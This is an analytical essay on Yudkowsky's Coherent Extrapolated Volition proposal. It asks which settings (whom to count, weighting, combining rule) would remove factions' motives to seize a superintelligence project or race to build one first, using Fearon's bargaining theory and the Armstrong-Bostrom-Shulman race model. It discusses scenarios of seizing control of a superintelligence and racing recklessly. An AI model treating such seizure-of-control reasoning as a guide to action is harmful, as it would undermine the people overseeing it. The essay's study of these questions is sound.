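# Choosing the settings of an extrapolated-volition AI so that no faction gains by seizing the project

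## The proposal, and the argument against giving anyone a reason to fight over it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would act on what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The essay is about what a superintelligence should do, assuming somebody already knows how to give it a goal and keep it there. He considered this part of what he called the Friendly AI problem easier than designing a goal system that does not wipe out the species, and far more tempting to argue about. To discourage such arguments, he announced that members of the SL4 mailing list would have to donate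 to the institute before debating what CEV would produce, with ten dollars buying 48 hours of debate.

The proposal answers most of the question of whose values an AI should serve. Programmers would still have to decide whom to count, how much, and by what rule, and each decision would benefit some people more than others. Yudkowsky wanted these decisions to leave nobody with a motive to fight over the project. Whether any set of decisions can do that depends on how the proposal works in detail.

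### Volition, decision and the first program

Yudkowsky uses "volition" in a narrow sense. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. A helper who knows the diamond is in B but gives him A has followed his instruction without helping him.

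In a second example, which requires more extrapolation, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Examining Fred's mind shows that he actually hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A future Fred who had fulfilled that hope would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He calls the gap between a person's present view and the extrapolated one "distance". At short distance, the person would agree as soon as somebody explained the result. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the present person could not understand the result. Yudkowsky does not recommend that people use this method on one another. He thinks a person should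 accept a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good.

CEV would do this for everyone at once. The program would model people as if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people form their views in the company of others. The program would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among the extrapolated wishes with no strong disagreement to counter it. The strength and clarity of a preference would matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a minor, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a firm and clear one of 10%. Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait.

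Yudkowsky calls the first program to do this work the "initial dynamic", and he did not expect it to last. Its main job would be to find out what program humanity would want in its place and then give way to it. The successor might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the same plan, in which the builders do not impress their personal values on the AI and the first program outputs new code that overwrites its own.

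Yudkowsky reports in his CEV essay that within two days of writing it, he saw he had conflated CEV as a first program with CEV as a lasting way to run the world. He demoted a set of detailed rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. A rule that demands compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also takes a compromise, so he no longer wanted such rules in the first program unless they left the program free to change. He kept the idea of starting from humanity's extrapolated volition, but added that he might scrap that too in 2005. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* goes further than the essay supports when it says he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

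But the program can revise its rules only by applying rules it already has. It cannot consult humanity on whom to include in "humanity" until it has a list of people to consult. As Yudkowsky puts it, "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He argues that, for the same reason, the program cannot adopt whatever definition of wisdom wiser people would choose without already having a definition of what would make them wiser. It can begin with the definition people would choose if they knew more, and repeat the process from there.

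### What people must fix by hand

People therefore have to make some choices, called the settings, before launch. Five of them matter most for who gains.

- The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the program starts from. The 2004 essay takes the human beings alive at the time, about six billion.
- The weighting is how much each of them counts. Yudkowsky gives programmers no larger vote than anyone else, and he strongly disliked a suggestion to weight people by wisdom and kindness.
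- The combining rule turns billions of wishes into one result. The essay offers coherence, with a lean towards caution: preventing an outcome takes less agreement than bringing one about.
- The depth of idealization is how far the program extrapolates before it takes an answer. Yudkowsky relies mainly on medium distance and would let very distant future selves object more easily than command.
- The programmers' role is whatever the builders keep for themselves. In the essay they may abandon the project before launch but may not steer it. Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, one person who sees the predicted result and answers only "proceed" or "stop".

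The program might later change any of these settings, but this only partly lowers the stakes, because the people in the first base would decide on the second. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that a selfish majority would use the first round to rewrite the program to serve only themselves. He also allows that different reasonable starting points might converge on the same final program or lead to different ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't worry him so long as the result is a good place to live. He offers to pick the AI's random seeds by rolling thirteen dice, arguing that small accidents shape history anyway.

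Factions have a reason to fight over a setting to the extent that they can foresee whom it will help. The dice are a poor comparison because nobody can tell which random seed favours France over Germany, whereas a base drawn only from believers would plainly favour believers. Yudkowsky expected the choices to concern mathematics and training method, with no mention of Democrats or Republicans. That seems right for most of the code, but it is much less convincing for the base and the weighting.

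### The argument of 2004

The essay lists seven motivations for CEV. One is to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", and Yudkowsky argues for it with two thought experiments.

In the first, a man named Dennis thinks it is only fair that he should own the world, so he would call CEV unfair. Yudkowsky notices that this objection always comes from other people on Dennis's behalf, never from Dennis. He therefore asks these third parties what they would advise him to do, but he deletes each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. "Give the world to me" then carries no instruction, and hardly anyone but Dennis wants Dennis to have the world, so the adviser is left to recommend a general policy. This discarded-name test is the first half of the argument.

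The second half considers a more difficult opponent, al-Qaeda. People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His short answer was that they would fail, as most others would, and the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. The argument then supposes that they were good enough to succeed.

1. Anyone able to solve the technical problem must be careful and in the habit of checking for mistakes. Yudkowsky supposes that these programmers extend the habit to their morals. They keep their beliefs, and would still reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men. They also fear that some error of their own could ruin the future of Islam.
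2. In search of safeguards, they imagine "an atheistic American Jew" who is writing the same AI. What could they tell him, so that even he would not ruin that future?
3. One of them suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. The others object that he would never take this advice, and might misread the book if he did. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from a deep error that he does not know he is making.
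4. The way to persuade him to accept such advice is to point out that he would want them to follow it too. So they adopt it themselves.
5. Yudkowsky then runs the exercise from his own side. The terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a self who knew more and had thought longer. Still afraid that his errors run deep, they would tell him to include the whole world. They cannot get him to include only Islam.
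6. Muslims make up only a quarter of the world, which would worry them. They would therefore ask for extrapolation to medium distance, far enough, as they see it, for everyone to come to Islam. On long distance neither side has a firm view, and both leave it to the medium-distance selves.

Each side ends by recommending that the other include everyone. The terrorists can accept this because they expect extrapolated humanity to agree with them, while Yudkowsky plainly expects something else. The agreement holds while nobody knows the result, and he would rather the terrorists did not see it in advance. If the project needs a Last Judge, he wants many safeguards around that person, so that the terrorists go on expecting Islam to triumph and are not tempted to interfere.

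Yudkowsky holds himself to the same rule. A correspondent worried that a majority of extrapolated people could override a right he considered inalienable. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor program will contain a bill of rights, but he refuses to put one in the first program. The al-Qaeda programmers would object to his list just as he would object to theirs, and he thinks he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. CEV doesn't guarantee any particular right, even to someone who cares more about that right than about peace among the builders.

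### Two motives, and two different remedies

A faction with a reason to fight may want to capture a project that somebody else is running, by force or law or by pressing for changes to the settings, or it may want to finish its own AI first. The 2004 essay is mostly about the first motive. *Aligned to whom?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025), explicitly addresses the second, describing CEV as an attempt to be fair to all potential stakeholders in a way that gives nobody an incentive to race.

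Removing the first motive requires only one project with settings that outsiders can accept and believe are real. Removing the second takes much more, because every project that might finish first needs such settings, and its rivals have to believe it has them. Suppose one team is building a fair version of CEV and another plans to give its founder control of the world. A third team has no reason to attack the first team, but it has a strong reason to finish before the second.

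If the al-Qaeda argument is sound, it serves both aims, because all careful builders would arrive at the same program and it would no longer matter who finished first. The argument does not apply to careless builders. Yudkowsky worried less about terrorists than about well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, who he thought were far more likely to build an AI first and just as likely to fill the solar system with something worthless. They may race for money or renown, and fair settings would not slow them down.

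### How much the argument assumes

Before reaching his conclusion, Yudkowsky excludes most of the people who would cause trouble. He sets aside projects run by people like Dennis, and then projects whose builders lack the moral caution to fear that they are flawed. This leaves only builders who would prefer not to give anyone a motive to fight. He considers whether they would still have something to fight over and writes, "I honestly don't know." He thinks that two such projects would probably agree that they did not know, and could then agree not to care. He could not test this on actual rivals, because at the time he knew of no more than one project that met his standard of moral caution.

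He is optimistic because he thinks a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. An altruist can cooperate because he cares about more than his own payoff, but everyone else is as tempted to betray as before. Here the argument depends entirely on the builders' character and not on the AI's settings, which is a real gap in a proposal that was supposed to remove the motive for seizing the project.

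The step from the imagined American to the real terrorists has a related weakness. In the thought experiment, the terrorists give up on "only Islam" because the American would refuse it, but nobody in their own laboratory will. The step therefore depends on their fear that they might be wrong in the same way he is. A builder who is certain of his creed, and afraid only of software errors, can go through the whole exercise and still write the creed into the program.

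The discarded-name test also misses many proposals that favor particular people by describing them instead of naming them. A reader makes this point, in effect, in a comment on *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on Arbital, which was a website of explanatory articles. In the comment, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes a program could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow present influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. None of the five proposals contains a name, but the comment clearly implies that Carol likes hers because she is rich.

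Yudkowsky has a second filter. He says that programmers who write their own standard of wisdom into the search for leaders are taking over the world by proxy, and he asks whether the reader would want al-Qaeda to do the same. This works well against words like "wise" and "kind", which each side would define in its own way, but it works badly against Carol's rule, because an outsider can roughly measure influence and the rule favours the influential whoever applies it. Together, the two filters shorten the list of possible settings considerably, but more than one remains.

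### The later restatement: agreeing early

The Arbital article leaves out the terrorists and makes the case in more political terms. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion forum, credits Yudkowsky and others and was last edited on 19 August 2023. According to the article, a primary purpose of CEV is to be a fairly simple ideal that people can accept while disagreeing about nearly everything beneath it.

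The article's analogy is a quarrel between two physicists over the mass of the electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would please neither. They could still agree to give the AI sound rules of inference and let it work out the answer. In the same way, people with different moral views might agree on a procedure. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because both physicists want the true figure, whichever it is, while a faction may want its own outcome however the inquiry turns out. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, since he thinks it unlikely that all people have the same underlying moral question in mind and accepts that Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated wishes to conflict.

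His reply concerns the other people involved. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, and needs support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Before anyone has computed a result, she has little to offer them. She would have to convince them that her extrapolated wishes will be closer to theirs than Bob's would be. At that point, the obvious thing for all of them to agree on is a program that extrapolates everybody. Arbital calls this a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because each expects the others to pick it.

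This argument is better than the one from 2004 because it depends less on people's good character. Alice can be entirely selfish and still end up in favour of including everyone. But the argument works only if she needs the others. If Alice already has the AI, or the army, she has no need to appeal to Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, and no reason to look for a position they could all agree on.

### A task for the second AI

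The restatement also changes when anyone should attempt CEV. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote as though the first superintelligence would run it. The Arbital article calls it much too hard for that. A CEV system would pursue an open-ended, self-referential goal without supervision, and somebody would have to teach it the human values involved in even terms such as "know more". For a first system, the article recommends a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out a limited job, chosen to remove the immediate danger from AI. The parties would agree beforehand to try CEV next. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was probably not a good move for "baseline humans", people of ordinary unenhanced intelligence, even if they had a long time to deliberate.

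By then he was asking much less of the first system. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why he expects AI to kill everyone, he says he would accept an AI that performed one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for the AI's values to match human values exactly.

In the 2025 supplement, he and Soares still present CEV as their answer to whose values a superintelligence should serve, once builders can aim an AI at all. They would count all living humans, because people who disagree could most easily settle on that default. On another page of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they confirm that they want humanity to build superintelligence someday, after backing off for the foreseeable future. For now, they call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp",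 and they regard the choice of values as a dangerous distraction from an international ban because it encourages governments to think of superintelligence as a prize.

If they are right that nobody can yet aim such a system, a faction that wins the race today gains nothing, and the fairness of the settings has no bearing on whether it should race. The settings begin to matter once aiming becomes possible. But in the Arbital plan, the first AI that anyone can aim is the Task AGI, which does not run CEV. Whoever controls it decides whether the second AI ever gets built as agreed. Yudkowsky sees this problem and suggests that the parties set up commitments or checks and balances in advance, so that the people in charge later are still working on CEV, but he does not say what these would be.

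## When a faction gains by seizing the project or racing to finish first

A faction that is thinking of seizing a CEV project, or of finishing its own AI first, has to weigh what the agreed settings would give it against a gamble. It might win control, a rival might win control, or the struggle might end in disaster for everyone. It does best to accept the settings if

value of the agreed settings ≥ (chance of winning × value of own control) + (chance a rival wins × value of rival control) + (chance of disaster × value of disaster) − cost of fighting.

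The right-hand side minus the left is the faction's gain from seizure. The settings give nobody a motive to fight if this gain is zero or negative for every faction strong enough to act.

In an invented example of how the condition works, two factions each have a 0.35 chance of winning, which leaves a 0.30 chance of disaster. Both value disaster at 0 and their own full control at 1, and fighting has no downside for them except the risk. The agreed settings would shape 10% of the future to each faction's wishes and leave the rest to other people.

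If each faction sees no value in a future under anyone else's control, fighting is worth 0.35 to it and accepting the settings only 0.10, so both fight. Now suppose the odds and shares stay the same, but each faction values rival control at 0.8 because it thinks a future run by others would still contain most of what it cares about. Fighting is then worth 0.35 + (0.35 × 0.8) = 0.63 and accepting the settings is worth 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.8) = 0.82, so both accept. A faction switches from fighting to accepting when it values rival control at about 0.45.

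A faction also has less to gain from fighting when the fight is more likely to end in disaster. Factions that see no value in each other's control would accept a 10% share once the chance of disaster reached 0.80, because each would then have only a 0.10 chance of winning. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can yet aim a superintelligence, the chance of disaster today is far above 0.80.

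The example favors the settings by assuming that they run as agreed and carry no risk themselves. A one-in-ten chance of disaster in the agreed project would cut 0.82 to about 0.74, which is still enough. Only much greater doubt about the project would bring the figure below 0.63, but rivals may well have that much doubt.

The hostile factions could also do better than fighting by splitting the whole future evenly between themselves and giving nothing to the people who cannot fight. This is awkward for CEV because the condition only requires the settings to satisfy the strong, and it helps explain why some people have proposed weighting wishes by political power.

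### Why rivals fight when a bargain exists

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war. In his model, two states, A and B, divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If both are risk-neutral, they would rather accept any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. Such divisions always exist because the losses are positive.

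In his numerical example, two players can share $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. The acceptance condition adds disaster and the value of a rival's victory to this calculation. Disaster makes fighting less attractive, as the $20 payments do, because it destroys what the factions are fighting over. In the hostile version of the example above, both factions would rather split the future than fight, as long as each got more than 0.35.

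Fearon assumes that leaders do not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a sure share equal to what the gamble would yield on average. He thinks this is plausible for most leaders, with Hitler a possible exception. He then considers three reasons why rational states might still fail to reach a bargain.

- **Private information.** If both players in the example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from fighting and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff for a better deal. An AI company could likewise exaggerate its lead to get more favourable settings, or hide it to avoid an attack.
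- **Inability to commit.** A bargain can be better than war for both sides and still fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. Fearon finds this less convincing as a cause of war, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

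What the first superintelligence does with the future can be divided in countless ways, even though control of it seems indivisible because only one team can build it first. CEV is one proposal for dividing that future. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that indivisible stakes are in fact a commitment problem. Even when the stakes cannot be divided, both sides prefer some agreements to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to keep them. For example, they could agree to a lottery, but the loser could refuse to hand over the prize.

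Powell also traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, after which one side has much less need to keep its promises. A superintelligence would produce a larger and faster shift than any in his cases. Under CEV, the other factions get their share only after launch, when whoever controls the machine needs them least. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this period and reaches a similar view, that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant and that commitment problems add more to it than private information does. Even if the settings met the acceptance condition for every faction, they could fail to prevent a fight if nobody believed the AI would be run with them.

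Better information does not always bring peace either. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If one faction wants to destroy another, an honest account of its wishes may lead the intended victim to attack first.

### How a race creates its own danger

The chance of disaster is a fixed number in the acceptance condition, but in a race it depends partly on how careful the teams choose to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice.

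There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The earlier example valued a rival's success at 0 and 0.8, which correspond to enmities of 1 and 0.2. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, cutting s from 1 to 0 raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

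Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

1. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, all teams choose full safety.
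2. Suppose each team knows only its own capability, x. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they have the most ground to make up.
3. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up would rather let it win than take the risks needed to overtake it.

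The algebra is correct. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, but the effect of extra teams depends on what teams know about capabilities and how much skill matters. When everyone knows every capability, extra teams increase the risk if there is any enmity. When nobody knows any capability, extra teams add no risk until en exceeds µ, which at the table's lower enmity first happens with a sixth team. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to come first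 in a large field. As for the number of real competitors, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The paper's best-known result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is the safest state, but the table shows that at low enmity the race is safer when every team knows everything than when each knows only its own strength. This partly eases a conflict with Fearon, who sees secrecy as a cause of war. Friendly rivals lose less by being open with each other, and openness also helps them reach an agreement.

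Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, among other ways. CEV would take agreement on aims as far as it can go. If every team planned to launch the same program with the same settings, a rival's success would be as good as one's own and enmity would be zero. The risk would then vanish from the table's first and last columns. But the formula for teams that know only their own capability still gives two teams a one-in-three chance of disaster. Each keeps its precautions low because taking more care would let a weaker, more reckless rival overtake it. At exactly zero enmity there is also an equilibrium in which every team chooses full safety. The teams' aims no longer conflict, but each team still needs to believe that the others are being careful.

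The model leaves out the people who worried Yudkowsky most. All its teams know how much risk they are taking, whereas a careless team may think it is taking none. The teams also all feel the same enmity towards one another, and it never exceeds 1, which excludes any faction that would rather see the world end than see a rival win.

### Later models and experiments

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players and finds that fear of a shared catastrophe is not enough to stop it. The catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each compares moving first with letting the other move first, and they race however large the catastrophe would be. If the model is right, warnings about the danger will not slow the racers unless something also reduces the prize for being first. Settings that were the same whoever won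 would reduce that prize.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful. It tentatively argues that a side's incentives favour racing only if its opponent also races, and that the opponent is much less likely to race if that side holds back. It takes no position on what to do if the opponent is certain to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint changes the other side's behaviour, which can't be settled with algebra.

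Experiments offer a little evidence. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step a round, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps but adds to its own risk of a setback. After each round from the fifth onward, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending. The leader then takes the prize, and tied leaders share it.

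*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a similar race responded to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the faction most likely to break an agreement is the one that thinks it is losing. The settings would have to appeal to that faction as well as to the front-runner.

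### Wishes that a small share can satisfy

The opening example assumed that a tenth of the future is worth a tenth of the whole, but many wishes are easier to satisfy than that. A faction that wants safety, long lives and a homeland for its people might need only 5% of the future's resources. A 10% share is then worth 1 to it, the same as the whole, so it accepts the share even if it sees no value in anyone else's control. A faction that wants as many shrines as the universe can hold gets only 0.10 from the same share, so it fights.

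William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this difference in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They imagine that most people have common-sense hopes for the future, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority turned the Milky Way into its utopia and the minority had every other reachable galaxy, both would get almost everything they wanted. In other cases, the same resources could serve two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both.

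Wealth could make such bargains easier or harder to strike. Most selfish wishes are quickly satisfied, so very rich people might turn to generous causes, where another galaxy can still do as much good as the last one. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some selfish wishes have no limit. A person might want endless copies of himself, or a bigger monument than his rival's. They estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what a 5% return would earn them. This is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that wealth reliably makes people generous.

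Two factions with unbounded wishes for different things have little to trade, and similar beliefs may not help. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could probably each make a better deal with Claudia than with each other. Similarly, a religious movement might find it easier to share the future with secular neighbours than with a rival sect.

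Factions have another reason to agree early, besides the Arbital argument that nobody yet knows whose wishes would win. Forethought notes that people who bargain now might be content with goods that satisfy them quickly, whereas the same people, once very rich, would want more and more of whatever they had not yet exhausted.

It also creates a difficulty for CEV in particular. Present leaders decide whether to fight, and a modest share may satisfy them. But the program would act on what people would want after much more thought, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such reflection might make unbounded wishes more common. A leader could accept the settings because he wants little for his country, then learn that his extrapolated self wants the galaxy. He may not care, since many people feel no loyalty to so distant a version of themselves. But then it is unclear why he would value a promise to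 carry out that version's wishes.

### Why a team that could win would include anyone else

For a team that is certain to win without disaster, the right-hand side of the condition is 1 minus the loss from fighting. If that loss is small, hardly any agreement can match it. Critics of CEV therefore ask why such a team would extrapolate anyone's volition except its own. Any sympathy or duty its members feel toward other people is already part of their own volition, so an AI serving only the team would act on those feelings as fully as the team wished. On this view, including everyone else can only move the result away from what the team wants, and the team should do it only under pressure. The dead, the unborn and the powerless cannot apply pressure, so they would have to rely on the team's kindness.

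One reply is that including everyone is fair, whether or not anyone could enforce it. The critics can accept this and say that if a builder cares about fairness, his own extrapolated volition will reflect that.

A better reply is that a builder may have flaws he cannot see, and consulting many minds may reveal errors that one mind would miss, even if all of them are flawed. The critics answer that the builder's extrapolated self could notice this and choose to consult everyone, but that works only if his flaws are mild enough for him to see the need. The imagined al-Qaeda programmers included the whole world because they feared that their flaws were not mild, and a builder who takes that fear seriously has reason to do the same.

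Some people would rather extrapolate a small team's volition than all of humanity's. If billions of people agree on little, a program that acts only on strong agreement may do almost nothing, whereas a few like-minded colleagues would give it clear instructions. They add that decent people's extrapolated wishes would respect everyone else. But if the team's result would closely match humanity's, the team loses little by including everyone, and if it wouldn't, outsiders have good reason to fear being left out.

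MacAskill and Moorhouse, at Forethought, give a different argument against seeking power for oneself. Suppose a person holds a billionth of the world's power and no two people would ever agree on what is good, even after long reflection. By increasing her power a hundredfold, she might raise the value of the future by about one millionth of what it would be if she ruled everything. If instead many people would come to agree, the future is already worth far more, and she could probably do more good by making it safer or better for everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should act mainly on this second possibility. They make an exception for anyone who can multiply their own power enormously, and a team about to finish the first superintelligence fits that exception.

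The pressure on a leading team is its most dependable reason to include others. Very few teams could be certain of winning, since a government can seize a laboratory and a rival can sabotage one. The team also has to agree on whose volition the AI would extrapolate, and its junior members might prefer a program that counts everyone to one that serves the founder. This pressure weakens as the team's lead grows.

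### How bad a dictator's volition would be

How a faction values control by a rival depends on which rival it imagines winning. People who favour racing often have a foreign dictator in mind and assume his victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. Others who follow the subject think this is wrong, at least if the AI carried out the dictator's extrapolated volition.

They argue that much of what a dictator does, such as rigging elections and destroying his rivals, he does to stay in power, and that with a superintelligence on his side he would no longer need to. He has friends and family, and he shares most people's sense of what is beautiful or funny. After long reflection he would probably want a universe full of thriving people, even if they admired him more than he deserved. He might punish his enemies horribly, but this would outweigh the good in such a future only if he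 created vast numbers of new victims, which few people would want to do.

The critics reply that some people enjoy domination for its own sake. Hatred can survive reflection, particularly if the person reflecting tries to protect it. A believer who thinks justice requires a hell might still want one after losing his faith in God. Some critics also consider endless torture, even of a few people, worse than no future at all. In the race model's terms, they put the enmity above 1.

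They also doubt that a dictator would let the AI extrapolate his wishes, and think he would more likely give it orders. Forethought suspects that most people would reject the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealized selves alien. It compares such people to politicians who choose advisers who already share their outlook. This is the critics' strongest point, because a faction that seizes the project also chooses the settings. Even if the optimists are right about the dictator's extrapolated volition, they may have shown little about what would happen if he won.

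Whether a team should race can depend on how much it values the dictator's victory. Suppose, in a second invented example, that racing would raise the team's own chance of winning by 0.20, raise the chance of disaster by 0.10, and lower the dictator's chance by 0.30. If his victory is worth 0.8 to the team, racing gains it 0.20 but loses it 0.24, so it should not race. If his victory is worth nothing to the team, racing gains it 0.20 and loses it nothing, so it should race.

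Even people who are optimistic about a dictator want wide representation in CEV, because handing the future to the fastest racer would reward whoever took the most risk with everyone's lives. Some have suggested that the other parties should perhaps commit to destroying the prize rather than let such a racer have it. The threat would remove the reason to race if racers believed it, but if they did not, carrying it out would cause the disaster everyone was trying to avoid.

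## Who is counted, and how the count can be manipulated

The 2004 essay proposes a base of all living humans. People have also proposed narrower and wider bases, each of which would shift influence from some factions to others. A base leads to a fight only if the people who lose out under it can obstruct the project.

| Base | Who gains | Who objects | Can the objectors obstruct the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
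| Contributors only | Builders and funders | Everyone else, including rival teams and governments | Yes |
| All living humans | People with little power today | Builders and rulers who expect more than one share; advocates for animals | Builders and rulers can; the advocates have much less power |
| All humans, living and dead | Movements that had more followers in the past | Most of the living | Yes |
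| Living and future humans | Groups that expect many descendants | Groups that expect few | Yes |
| All mammals | Other mammals | Most humans | Yes |
| All sapient beings anywhere | Unknown aliens | Nearly all humans | Yes |

Counting only some living humans leaves out people who can fight over the project. If the AI counts all living humans and other beings too, it shifts some influence from people who can fight to beings who can't.

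Counting only contributors would also reward people for forcing their way in. A government that controls a laboratory's electricity could threaten to cut it off unless the builders counted its officials as contributors.

Counting the dead would leave the living heavily outnumbered. Demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have been born, so the eight billion or so alive today would have less than a tenth of the influence. Followers of a religion that was once common and is now rare might expect to gain, although extrapolation would change the views of its dead followers along with everyone else's. The AI would also have very little evidence of what most of the dead wanted, so almost any faction could claim that its ancestors were on its side without anyone being able to check.

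Counting future people is circular, because how many there will be, and who they are, depends on what the AI does, which depends on whose wishes it follows. If the program counted everyone who would be born under a given plan, a movement that intended to fill the galaxy with believers could claim their votes in advance.

Other mammals outnumber humans many times over, so counting them equally would make humans a small minority. The widest base Arbital considers is every sapient being that the superintelligence suspects exists, in this universe or any other. Many of these beings might have wishes as alien to humans as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae eat other insects alive.

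### Three replies to a wider base

People often ask why CEV should leave out mammals, and Arbital offers three replies.

1. **Possible error.** The builders might be wrong to think that mammals matter so much. If people would come to care about mammals after learning more and thinking longer, the extrapolation will find this out and act on it. Putting mammals in the base from the start could make a mistake permanent.
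2. **Strange wishes.** Extrapolated animals might want things that no friend of animals would accept. They might outvote humanity and choose a world in which today's animals become God-Emperors and rule over other animals that suffer.
3. **Politics.** Some people do not care about animals, and everyone needs to avoid a fight over who rules the world. Those who do care can spend part of their own influence on protecting them.

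A vegan might answer the political reply by saying that she should not have to give up any of her influence to get justice. But the programmers have no more reason to listen to her than to someone who doesn't care about animals, and they are not proposing to let animals suffer. According to the article, few people are likely to gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide whatever they need, so a small minority that felt strongly could probably prevent it.

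The article admits that the replies about error and strange wishes would also justify counting only the builders. If the builders ought to include everyone, their own extrapolated wishes will lead the AI to do so, as the critics of CEV argued. If they ought not to, starting with everyone makes the mistake permanent. Just as a person can care about a cow without wanting to give it a vote, a builder can care about strangers and still fear that the strangers' extrapolated wishes contain something horrible.

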